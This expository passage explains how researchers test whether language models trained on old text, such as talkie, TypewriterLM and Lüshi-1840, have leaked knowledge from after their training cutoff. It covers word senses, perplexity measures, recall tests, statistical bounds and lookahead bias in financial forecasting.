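Asking a model to use or define a word is a more specific test than dating its prose. Luo and colleagues asked one post-trained version of TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings changed with industrialisation. It gave meanings linked to the railways or modern trade for "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", defining a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". It gave earlier meanings for "coach", "stamp", "matches", "fellow" and "railway". It described a coach as having two horses, and its definition of "matches" was unrelated to lighting fires.

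These answers show that the model learned meanings from different parts of its period, but they cannot reveal a leak. All nine words changed meaning between 1700 and 1913, the years its corpus covers, so the model could have learned either meaning without a leak. Luo and colleagues also caution that the wording of the question may affect which meaning the model gives.

An auditor testing a cutoff needs words that gained a meaning after it. Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsule with "computer", and it wrote about an enlarged lung "infiltrated with pus". They attribute this to a chain of Victorian associations from calculation to medical statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that a small model often writes something irrelevant when prompted with a rare word. The answer contains no hint of the modern meaning, but a model this weak might have given it even after training on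 a few pages about electronic computers.

Fittschen and colleagues designed a test that allows for weak models. They divided English texts from 1750 to 1940 into five periods and trained small models from scratch on 10 million tokens from each. They also fine-tuned a modern model, Llama 3, on the same texts. Each model then had to complete dictionary examples with the final word missing, and it succeeded if the right word was among its 100 most probable answers. If $l$ is a model's success rate on meanings that appeared after its period and $r$ its success rate on earlier ones, then

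$$\text{normalised leakage}=\frac{l}{r}$$

Dividing by $r$ matters because a better model completes more sentences of every kind. A model that completes 40% of the earlier examples and 10% of the later ones and a model that completes 20% and 5% have the same normalised leakage, 0.25.

Even after this correction, the fine-tuned models did too well on later meanings. One example ends with the police towing a car to a "car pound", a sense that the dictionary dates to 1970. The version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on texts from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" as the most likely word, while the models trained from scratch on the same texts did not rank it in their top 100. Fine-tuning had shifted Llama 3 towards the older texts without removing what it had learned about cars.

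But a model can get some later meanings right without having seen them. The models trained from scratch on the earliest period ranked "silver" about twelfth in a sentence about winning "three gold and a silver", although people did not use the word alone for a medal until much later. The mention of gold probably made "silver" easy to predict. The models also ranked "line" fourteenth in "the end of the line", a figurative sense that the dictionary dates to 1948. Fittschen and colleagues searched the training text and found no example of that construction, but they found families and armies whose "line" could end, which may have been enough for the models to predict the word. An auditor without access to the corpus could easily have mistaken this result for a leak. A single correct completion is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless nothing in older usage would suggest the word, as with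 "car pound".

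## Measuring how surprised a model is by later text

An auditor learns little from a single completion such as "car pound", but a computer can score thousands of passages with little effort. Each passage is scored by the model's surprise, which is higher the lower the probability the model assigns to the text. If a model has learned nothing about the years after its cutoff, its surprise should on average be higher for text about those years than for text about earlier ones. An auditor can measure surprise from token probabilities without asking the model any questions.

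### Bits per byte

The calculation starts from the probability that the model gives to the whole passage. The negative logarithm of that probability is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is larger for less probable text. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and dividing by the length of the passage makes long and short passages comparable:

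$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{NLL in nats}}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}$$

Each letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English text takes up one byte of computer storage. Suppose a model gives a 60-byte sentence an NLL of 50 nats. That is 50 / (0.693 × 60), or about 1.20 bits per byte. A model trained on text about the event the sentence describes might give it an NLL of 35 nats, or about 0.84 bits per byte.

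Many researchers instead use perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average NLL per token. It works well for comparing one model's scores on different texts, but it can mislead when comparing models that split text into different tokens. If one model splits the 60-byte sentence into 15 tokens and another splits it into 12, an NLL of 50 nats gives a perplexity of about 28 for the first and 64.5 for the second, even though both models assign the sentence the same probability and have the same bits per byte.

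### Effective cutoffs

Developers of modern models often state a single cutoff for all their training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether these dates match what the models learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. A page keeps its subject and much of its wording from one month to the next, so differences in a model's surprise between versions come mostly from the edits.

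A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose pages give the lowest average perplexity. Each month's average uses the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for another source, such as news.

Three of the models were trained only on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. As expected, their perplexity was lowest for text from that month. But RedPajama's perplexity was lowest for text from 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

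Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found two causes for such mismatches. First, developers' programs for removing duplicates had missed many copies of the same page. In one collection, two copies of the article on China's Qing dynasty differed only in their reference numbers. RedPajama's web data contained ten identical copies of a passage about the actor Adam Sandler. Second, new web data contains a lot of old text. A 2023 collection from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, includes many old versions of Wikipedia pages, some from as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.

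An effective cutoff therefore shows which period's text influenced a model most, but the model may also have learned from much later text, so the cutoff is a poor test for leakage. If RedPajama's developers had claimed that its Wikipedia text ended in 2019, the perplexity curve would have supported the claim, even though the dataset included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

The method worked better on news articles, which publishers seldom rewrite from month to month. Cheng and colleagues scored 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For every model they tested this way, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web data in the Pile ended.

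### The year implied by verb tense

An auditor can also estimate a model's cutoff without any dated documents. In a test by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the model reads a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and gives probabilities for the next word. The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", and compare them with the total for "is", "are" and "will". They repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The implied current year is the first year $y$ for which the past tense is less probable:

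$$\text{implied year}=\min\{\,y: P_y(\text{past})<P_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method from *Dated Data*. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Cheng and colleagues were estimating a date for Wikipedia alone, not for the newest text of any kind. Verb tense also gave dates that were too early for several models, including 2021 for RedPajama, whose training data ran to June 2023.

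The year a model gives as the current one can be quite different from the year its verbs imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the stated year comes mainly from post-training. When they instructed one small model that the current year was some other year between 1900 and 2250, its stated year matched the instruction 94.6% of the time, but the year its verbs implied matched only 1.7% of the time. This may help explain why talkie could behave as if it were 1860 even though it had information about the Second World War.

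Verb tense could therefore help expose a modern model that someone had only prompted to act like a historical one. But some larger models shifted more often, one for 53.3% of the target years. A developer could also change the result by editing a model's weights. The researchers did this with a small model and moved its implied year to within six years of each of eight targets, including 1988 and 2223.

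This test would also miss a small leak. Suppose a model has read millions of pages from before 1930 and ten books from the 1950s. The older pages would probably still make "will" more likely than "was" after "In 1950 there", even if the model had learned facts from the ten books.

### Words that appeared suddenly

A new name can give a much sharper signal than grammar. For *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a small model for each year from 2011 to 2022 on news and Wikipedia text available by the end of that year. Perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus", with no surrounding text, was very high for the models from before the pandemic and very low for the later ones.

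They also trained the 2022 model further on text from earlier years, a common way to make a model represent the past. These adapted models had much lower perplexity on both words than models trained only on text from before the pandemic. The pattern was the same for the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Even when adapted to text from two years before a leader's inauguration, the models had lower perplexity on the leader's name than the models trained from scratch did. As with the fine-tuned Llama 3, training on old text had not removed the later knowledge.

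High perplexity on a word doesn't show that the training text lacked it. Virologists used "coronavirus" for decades before 2020, and the earlier training sets probably contained a few examples from coverage of SARS or MERS. The models trained on them still had very high perplexity on the word.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, report a similar pattern for ordinary text. They trained 12 models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found that perplexity reversed direction at each model's cutoff. Their cutoffs are based on when Common Crawl collected each page. A page collected in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything written in 2016. Filtering by collection date is therefore a good way to exclude later text, but it lets in old pages that can make the effective cutoff too early.

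### Surprise at historical events

Historical models need a test that covers many decades. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise, in bits per byte, at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise increased after talkie's 1930 cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Leakage is not the only possible explanation for the gradual rise. Many people and institutions of the 1920s were still in the news in the 1930s, so descriptions of the later decade would contain many familiar names even if nothing had leaked. Talkie's known leaks, which concern the 1930s and 1940s, would also have reduced its surprise at events from those decades. The curve alone cannot show how much each contributed.

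For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built a larger test called HISTORY-EVENT from all 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries, covering 1700 to 2025. Each model first reads a fixed request for its opinion of the following event, then a description of the event and a sentence giving the year. Only the description and the year sentence count towards the score.

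| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the small set | 1913 | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
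| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Post-training increased talkie's and TypewriterLM's surprise at events on both sides of their cutoffs but hardly changed their ratios. The ratio is therefore more useful than either average for comparing versions of one model, but less useful for comparing different models. TimeCapsule, for example, is a weak model that predicts even descriptions of events from its own period badly, so its score has less room to get worse on later events. Its ratio is the lowest, but this isn't evidence that it has the most leakage.

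Llama 3.1, the modern model in the table, appears to have the same sort of boundary as talkie. But its cutoff is in 2023 and the timelines end in 2025, so its second average covers only 38 events, compared with the many hundreds the timelines list from after 1930. A few long or oddly worded entries could change that average noticeably, and all 38 events come from a short period with its own subjects and names.

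Llama is more useful as a control for the earlier cutoffs. Its surprise stays fairly flat over the centuries and falls slightly for more recent periods. If Wikipedia's descriptions of events simply became harder to predict after 1913 or 1930, Llama's surprise would rise at those dates too. This supports the view that the rises for talkie and TypewriterLM come largely from their training text. However, Llama was probably trained on these Wikipedia timelines, which could hide real differences in how hard the descriptions are to predict.

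Luo and colleagues found that surprise begins to rise shortly before each historical model's cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so a corpus that ends in 1913 contains much less about 1912 than about 1880. An auditor should therefore expect the rise to start a little early and shouldn't treat its start as an exact cutoff.

### Topic, wording and sources

A text can surprise a model for reasons unrelated to its date. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) gives the example of "distortions-sensitive" in a scientific abstract. Llama 3 gave the first token of this expression a probability of about two in a million. The words are old and the expression is easy to understand, but few people would phrase the idea that way.

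Subject matter can also change at the cutoff. Timelines of the late twentieth century contain more about spaceflight and computing than those of the nineteenth. A model without later text will predict the vocabulary of these subjects poorly, even in sentences that reveal no later fact. The missing text does cause the rise in surprise, but the rise reflects unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar events. Conversely, a model could learn the vocabulary of aviation from early magazines and predict a description of a 1950s flight fairly well, even if its training text never mentioned that flight.

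The year in each HISTORY-EVENT item can also raise the NLL. If a model gives "1950" a thousandth of the probability it gives "1890" after "This took place in", the NLL rises by about 10 bits. If the description and the sentence with the year total 100 bytes, the date alone adds 0.10 bits per byte, more than a quarter of TypewriterLM's increase of 0.37. An auditor could check for this by scoring the description without the year.

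Wikipedia's editors write about 1750 and 1950 in much the same modern English, which probably makes all the events harder for historical models. This wording would affect the before-and-after comparison only if the style of the entries also changed with the period they describe. Wording can affect results even when the subject stays the same. In Luo and colleagues' HellaSwag experiment, older prose helped TypewriterLM and hurt a modern model.

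Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, controlled for several of these problems. Lüshi-1840 is a model of classical Chinese that learned from 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. The test text is a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927, with a year-by-year account of the period from 1645 to 1911. Using one work keeps the genre constant, and a single compiler drafted the chapters on 1736 to 1874. Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern reference model, so that passages hard for both would have less effect. If $h_M$ is the surprise of the model under test and $h_R$ that of the reference model, the statistic is

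$$\frac{h_M(\text{after})\,/\,h_R(\text{after})}{h_M(\text{before})\,/\,h_R(\text{before})}$$

"Before" means events up to 1820, and "after" means events after 1840. The ratio for Lüshi-1840 was 1.38, compared with 0.99 to 1.01 for four modern general-purpose models. But other models of older Chinese text also had ratios above 1, including one that scored 1.09 even though its training text included the history used in the test. A rise in surprise is therefore not enough to show that a model's training text stopped at the cutoff.

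To isolate the effect of the training text, Liu trained smaller models with the same design. One learned from the pre-1840 corpus, and another learned from the same corpus plus court records and other books from the following decades, which increased the text by 2.7%. With the added text, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models were nearly equally surprised by every decade up to the 1810s and began to differ in the 1820s, the decade when the added court records begin. This is good evidence that surprise responds to later text in the training data, at least in this amount.

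The experiment also showed how much the result depends on sources. The corpus was meant to include everything up to 1840, but surprise started to rise around 1820. The court chronicles that make up most of its Qing material stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. In the test history's sections on the years up to 1820, 17% of six-character sequences also occurred in the training text. That share fell to 13% for the 1820s, 9% for the 1840s and 2% to 4% after that. Liu concludes that the test measures how much a model has read of the sources behind the test text, and that the shape of a curve cannot give an exact cutoff.

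A change of test text can even create a false boundary. Liu used a history of the Ming dynasty for events before 1644 and the Qing history for later ones, and an earlier version of the model appeared to have a boundary at 1644. But the Qing history also has some chapters on 1616 to 1643. The model's surprise relative to the reference was 1.27 on these chapters, compared with 1.04 for the same years in the Ming history, so the jump came from the change of book. Spelling and punctuation had a smaller effect. The ratio for Lüshi-1840 rose from 1.34 to 1.38 when Liu converted the test text to the conventions of the training corpus.

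Levine and colleagues have built a good control for talkie, a model they call its "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web text. An auditor could give both models the same event descriptions and check whether the gap between their scores widens for events after 1930. Comparing the models would remove some of the effect of descriptions that are hard for any model of that design, though the gap would still reflect other differences between old books and the web.

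### Why averages hide small leaks

A clear rise at the cutoff supports a claim that most later text was missing. It says much less about a claim that all of it was. Suppose that 1% of the later events in HISTORY-EVENT were as familiar to talkie as the earlier ones. Its average for later events would change by

$$0.01\times(1.605-1.138)\approx 0.005$$

The leak would lower an average of 1.605 bits per byte to 1.600. If individual events varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits per byte, the average of 1,000 events would vary by about 0.013 through chance alone, about 2.5 times the effect of the leak. More events would reduce this variation, but the auditor would still not know what the average should have been without the leak.

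Even this calculation is generous, because knowing a fact usually makes only a few words of a sentence more predictable. The two models that gave "Franklin Roosevelt" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.89 differ by about 6.5 bits on that name. In a 100-byte description, this difference would lower the score by only 0.065 bits per byte, and a description that scored 1.54 instead of 1.605 would not stand out. If 1% of later events leaked this way, talkie's average would fall by less than 0.001 bits per byte.

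Liu's experiment gives a rough idea of how large a leak has to be to be detectable this way. Adding 2.7% of later text lowered the ratio by 0.17. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, adding 0.05% would lower it by about 0.003, which is less than the 0.005 difference Liu found between two training runs of the pre-1840 model on the same corpus. The real corpus for Lüshi-1840 has at least four books that appear to be from after 1840, which make up 0.05% of its text, along with modern editors' notes and late prefaces. None of Liu's tests on the model detected them.

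Auditors can reduce this dilution by scoring only the words most likely to reveal a leak. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a version of perplexity that averages only over proper nouns, which are identified in each page by a program. In the Roosevelt example, the name takes up 18 bytes, so the same 6.5 bits would change the score by 0.36 bits per byte instead of 0.065.

Names pose a separate problem because some are common whatever the date. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, found this with TLM-1, which predicts words and dates together and inspired talkie's surprise test. They had it fill the gap in "President ___ made a speech today" for each year from 1990 to 2019, and it predicted Obama every time. When they gave the four most likely names equal starting odds and used only the evidence about dates to choose between them, the model matched each president to the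 right years. Similarly, talkie's low surprise at "President Roosevelt" might come entirely from newspapers about Theodore Roosevelt.

An auditor should therefore look at individual events as well as the average. One way is to list the later events that talkie predicts almost as well as its modern twin does, then check their descriptions for names or phrases that an old newspaper could have supplied. Events whose descriptions contain none are good candidates for direct questions. Luo and colleagues also consider surprise insufficient to rule out leakage, and they test recall. Scores for a whole document can help show whether it was in the training data, but this requires different comparisons.

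A well-chosen prompt can reveal later text that average surprise misses, as it did with Liu's earlier model. The model's training text was supposed to stop at 1840, but it contained the name of the reign that began in 1875 more than 2,600 times. The model's surprise at later events did not reveal this. Liu then gave it the names of the Qing reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. The most probable next character was the first in the name of the next reign, which began in 1851. After Liu redated and cleaned the corpus and trained a new model, that character fell to 203rd.

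## Asking for later facts, and telling memory from inference

Liu listed the Qing reigns and let the model continue, which was in effect a question with one right answer. A recall test consists of many such questions, each about a fact the developers say they excluded. A correct answer suggests a leak unless the model could have guessed or inferred it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact was excluded, because some models answer badly even on subjects their training text covered well.

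### Presidents and major events

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, gave a short recall test to 26 versions of ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had tuned every version to follow instructions on over 425,000 examples that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had judged free of anything from after 1999. Six prompts listed three US presidents in order, with the years they took office, and left a blank for the next one. Six others described an event and stopped just before the key word, such as "SARS" for the 2003 outbreak of a virus.

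The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right when the answer fell before their cutoffs, but none of 73 presidents and none of 76 events when it fell after.

These totals overstate how thorough the test was. The developers trained each version by continuing from the previous year's, so neighbouring versions tend to give the same answers. No version was tested on more than 11 questions about the years after its own, and a model that could answer 24% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 11 wrong.

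Twelve of the 16 mistakes about earlier presidents were failures to name Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009. All ten versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 gave George W. Bush instead, although their training text covered most or all of Obama's presidency. This is a further warning, because the question would have supported a claim that those ten models knew nothing after 2008.

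### Recall on both sides of the cutoff

Luo and colleagues asked enough questions to estimate how often a model recalls events. For each event in HISTORY-EVENT, the collection behind their surprise test, they asked whether the model knew of it, what it was and what year it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, then any that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not explain and date, which left 1,744 events. Gemini also marked the answers under two rules. The strict rule required the right year and another correct detail, while the relaxed rule required only the detail.

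| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the large set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the small set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
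| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsule showed the least knowledge of events after its cutoff, but also the least of events before it. Under strict marking it recalled nothing from its own period, so it might have scored zero on later events even if its corpus had contained plenty of twentieth-century text. Luo and colleagues also argue that failing on later events counts in a model's favour only if the model can recall earlier ones.

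The 0.1% in the table is one answer out of 1,168, probably the untraced one about the International Labour Organization. Strict marking is good for confirming leaks like this but can miss those that come with a wrong date, as in Talkie's answer about Roosevelt, which put two 1933 laws in 1935. Relaxed marking catches more leaks, but it also gives a model credit for adding a plausible detail that happens to be true, so it works best for finding answers worth reading.

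Using Gemini to choose the questions also limits the test, because this favours events that a modern model knows well, while a stray volume in the corpus may be about something much more obscure.

### What a score of zero rules out

The two halves of the table can be combined to estimate how large a leak the test could have missed. Let $\ell$ be the share of later events that leaked, and $r$ the chance that the model recalls a leaked event when asked about it. The model should then answer a share $\ell r$ of the later questions correctly. If it answers none of $n$ questions, the 95% upper bound is the value of $\ell$ at which $n$ misses in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

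$$(1-\ell r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{r}\approx\frac{3}{nr}$$

For the post-trained talkie, $n$ is 1,025, so the numerator of the first fraction is about 0.29%. Talkie recalled only 34.5% of earlier events, and dividing by 0.345 to account for this raises the largest plausible leak to about 0.85%, or nearly nine of the 1,025 events.

The TypewriterLM base model recalled none of the 1,168 later events, which gives a slightly lower starting figure of 0.26%. But it recalled only 0.9% of earlier events, so the bound is about 29%. More than 300 of the later events could have leaked without the test finding one. For TimeCapsule, $r$ is zero, so there is no bound.

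The calculation assumes that a model recalls leaked facts as readily as facts from its own period, which makes the bound too low. Models generally recall a fact better the more often it appears in their training data. Hundreds of books in talkie's corpus probably discuss the Battle of Waterloo, but a leaked fact may appear in only one misdated volume. If talkie recalled leaked events only a tenth as readily as earlier ones, the bound would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%.

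The count of zero correct answers might also not hold in another run. In an earlier run, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933. One correct answer out of 1,025 would have raised the bound from 0.85% to about 1.3%.

Asking more questions would tighten the bound, and so would making the model better at answering them. Post-training improved talkie's recall so much that the same score of zero gives a bound of about 10% for the base model and 0.85% for the post-trained one. An auditor with access to the weights could therefore tune a weak model on questions about its own period before asking it about later periods, as long as the tuning examples contain no later facts.

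### Lucky guesses and unpredictable facts

A correct answer needs checking too. In an earlier test, He and colleagues had ChronoBERT fill in the name of the president inaugurated after each of six elections. The version with a 2020 cutoff correctly gave "Trump" for 2024, but it also gave "Trump" for 2016 and 2020. They attributed the correct answer to a tendency to name a recent or famous president.

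Bayes' rule can weigh such an answer as it weighed the words of an undated text. Suppose a model trained on text about the 2024 election would answer "Trump" 90% of the time, and a model without that text would do so 30% of the time. That answer would only triple the odds of a leak. By contrast, a model without later text might produce the title of a law drafted after its cutoff once in a million attempts. Even if a model trained on later text produced the title only one time in ten, that answer would multiply the odds of a leak by 100,000.

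Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, built their tests around facts nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2, which was trained on text from after 2020, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from autumn 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only what people knew at the time of the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%.

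A word like "pandemic" is harder to interpret, because a careful forecaster in 2019 might have used it. Sarkar and Vafa therefore repeated the exercise with calls from autumn 2018 and risks for 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% of the answers about 2020. The increase is hard to explain without a leak, although no single mention proves one.

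They also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. They assume that nobody can predict such close races. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, so anyone repeating this test should check that the biographies they use were written before the vote.

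Hindsight can also enter through the choice of documents, even if every document predates the cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa describe a corpus covering only companies that later survived, which would make a model too optimistic about small firms. Historical models may have a similar bias, since libraries tended to keep books by authors whom later readers valued. If a model with a 1913 cutoff picks out the young novelists who later became famous, the reason might be that their early books are the ones that survived.

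### Models that cannot know the answer

For many facts, nobody can say in advance how often a model that was not trained on later text would guess right, so this rate has to be measured. A memory-free baseline is the score, on the same questions, of a model or rule that cannot know the answers.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show why this matters. They gave models nothing but a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate had put US economic growth above or below 2% a year. They scored the models by AUC, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks the strong quarters above the weak ones. If $s$ is how strongly the model favours "above", then for a randomly chosen strong quarter and a randomly chosen weak one,

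$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{strong}}>s_{\text{weak}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{strong}}=s_{\text{weak}})$$

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random answers average 0.5. But a model can exceed 0.5 without remembering any outcome. Suppose growth was strong in 28 of 40 quarters in one decade and 16 of 40 in the next. A model that gives every date in the first decade the same high score and every date in the second the same low score has an AUC of 0.65. It may just associate the first decade with good times.

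Models that could not have known the outcomes still scored above 0.5 in the study, with a highest headline figure of 0.64. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The weakest of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seems to remember something if its score is compared with 0.5, but it is only 0.02 above 0.64, which leaves little for memory to explain. Mistral-7B's 0.83 is well above either baseline.

The baseline is uncertain because ChronoGPT's score depends on the version used and the quarters tested. The version that scored 0.64 has a 2011 cutoff, so its training text could have covered 47 of the 100 quarters. It scored about 0.6 on the other 53. A version with a 2019 cutoff scored 0.70 on the 21 quarters it could not have known, but the margin of error is very wide with so few quarters. Arunkumar and colleagues also built a stricter baseline by answering each question with the version of ChronoGPT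 whose training text ended the year before. It scored 0.48, and six of the seven modern models beat it by more than chance would easily explain.

The best-supported conclusion is that most of the modern models remember which years had strong growth. Too few years mixed strong and weak quarters to show whether the models remember individual quarters. Size also complicates the comparison, because the memory-free models have about 1.5 billion weights, the modern ones have up to 14 billion, and a larger model might guess better even without later text. The ideal baseline would have the same size and design as the model under test and an earlier cutoff, but training it would cost money.

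A baseline from one set of questions can't be used for another. The researchers also gave models the dates when the US central bank changed interest rates and asked whether it raised or lowered them. One memory-free baseline scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered. The researchers couldn't tell what pattern it had picked up, so they drew no conclusion from the modern models' scores of 0.64 to 0.95.

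An auditor could apply the same method to HISTORY-EVENT, where the post-trained talkie got about nine later events right under relaxed marking. Putting the same questions to a model of similar ability with a much earlier cutoff would help estimate how many of the nine were luck. No such model exists yet, and the weaker historical models in the table would make the baseline too low.

It would be easier to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a chosen date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this with 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They told the model to assume a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The correct answer was always "no", but with a plain instruction the model gave it only 72% of the time. Their best prompt, which made the model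 restate its cutoff and recall relevant earlier facts first, raised this to 89.5%. Even with that prompt, the model still used later knowledge in about one answer in ten, and that knowledge may also have influenced its other answers.

### Whether models use what they remember

Economists need to know both whether a model has later knowledge and whether that knowledge changes its work, so they combine recall tests with tasks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), by Gao, Jiang and Yan, measures recall by giving a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the probability that the model answers anything other than "unknown" drops sharply for dates after the model's cutoff.

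In *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, Ye (2026) examined models working as agents, which searched for information and decided what to read next. In each of 48 tasks, the agent had to say which of two public companies would grow its revenue faster in the following year. The search tool returned only company filings from before a set date. Each task had two versions, one with the companies' real names and one with labels such as "Company_A".

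Ye first asked the models for the companies' later revenues without giving them any documents. A version of Qwen came within 5% of the right figure in 49% of its answers, and a version of DeepSeek in 84%. Some of this may be extrapolation, since a model that repeats the previous year's revenue will be within 5% if the company grew by 3%. A rule that repeated the previous year's growth would make a useful baseline, because it needs no memory of the later figures.

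Before running the agents, Ye predicted that real names would lead them to spend more of their research on the company whose future they remembered better. Instead, Qwen showed no clear shift, and DeepSeek spent a smaller share of its research on that company. DeepSeek may have looked less because it already had the answer, but a follow-up experiment only weakly supported this explanation. When Ye gave DeepSeek one company's future revenue, its research hardly changed, but its final choice moved towards that company in 17 tasks, moved away from it in four, and stayed the same in 27.

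Removing the names did not stop the models from recognising many of the companies, either. From three anonymised passages, Qwen identified the company 66% of the time and DeepSeek 79%. Sarkar and Vafa found similar results with GPT-4, which named 70% of companies from calls with the names blanked out. The difference between named and anonymised tasks can therefore understate how much an agent relies on later knowledge. Qwen chose correctly in 36 of 48 tasks with real names and 31 without them, while DeepSeek got 29 in both. With so few tasks, Qwen's five extra correct answers could easily be due to chance.

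Measuring how memory affects forecasts takes a great deal of data. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read central-bank statements and fed the results into a program that estimated current economic growth. When models that had seen later text replaced the memory-free reader, the errors ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller. But the test could reliably detect only a reduction of 8.8% or more, so it doesn't show whether memory helped.

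He and colleagues instead compared profits from trading on models' classifications of news headlines as good or bad for a company. When each year's trades used only versions of ChronoGPT from before that year, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return for the risk taken) of 0.95. With two modern models, the ratios were 1.53 and 1.76. Since 0.95 is 54% of 1.76, He and colleagues take 54% as the minimum share of the better modern model's performance that would remain without leakage. The rest could come from hindsight or from the modern model's better grasp of language.

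### A model that rediscovers relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Einstein completed this theory of gravity in 1915. A correct answer is the goal of this test, but if a model gave one, an auditor would have to work out whether it had reasoned its way there or read about the theory.

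Much of what Einstein used was already in print by 1911, so the auditor would first need to separate those parts from the later ones:

| Detail in the model's answer | First published | Likely source if the cutoff is the end of 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally | 1907 | Training text |
| Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts | 1882 | Training text |
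| The Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds | 1911 | Training text |
| The Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.7 arcseconds | 1915 | Discovery or leak |
| An eclipse in 1919 confirmed the bending | 1919 | Leak |
| The term "black hole" for a collapsed star | 1960s | Leak |

The two figures for starlight make a good test because they come from different theories. In 1911 Einstein derived an angle of

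$$\alpha=\frac{2GM}{c^2R}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. General relativity doubles this, because mass also curves space. A model could reach the doubled value by reasoning, since it follows from the theory. It could also have read it in a newspaper from 1919.

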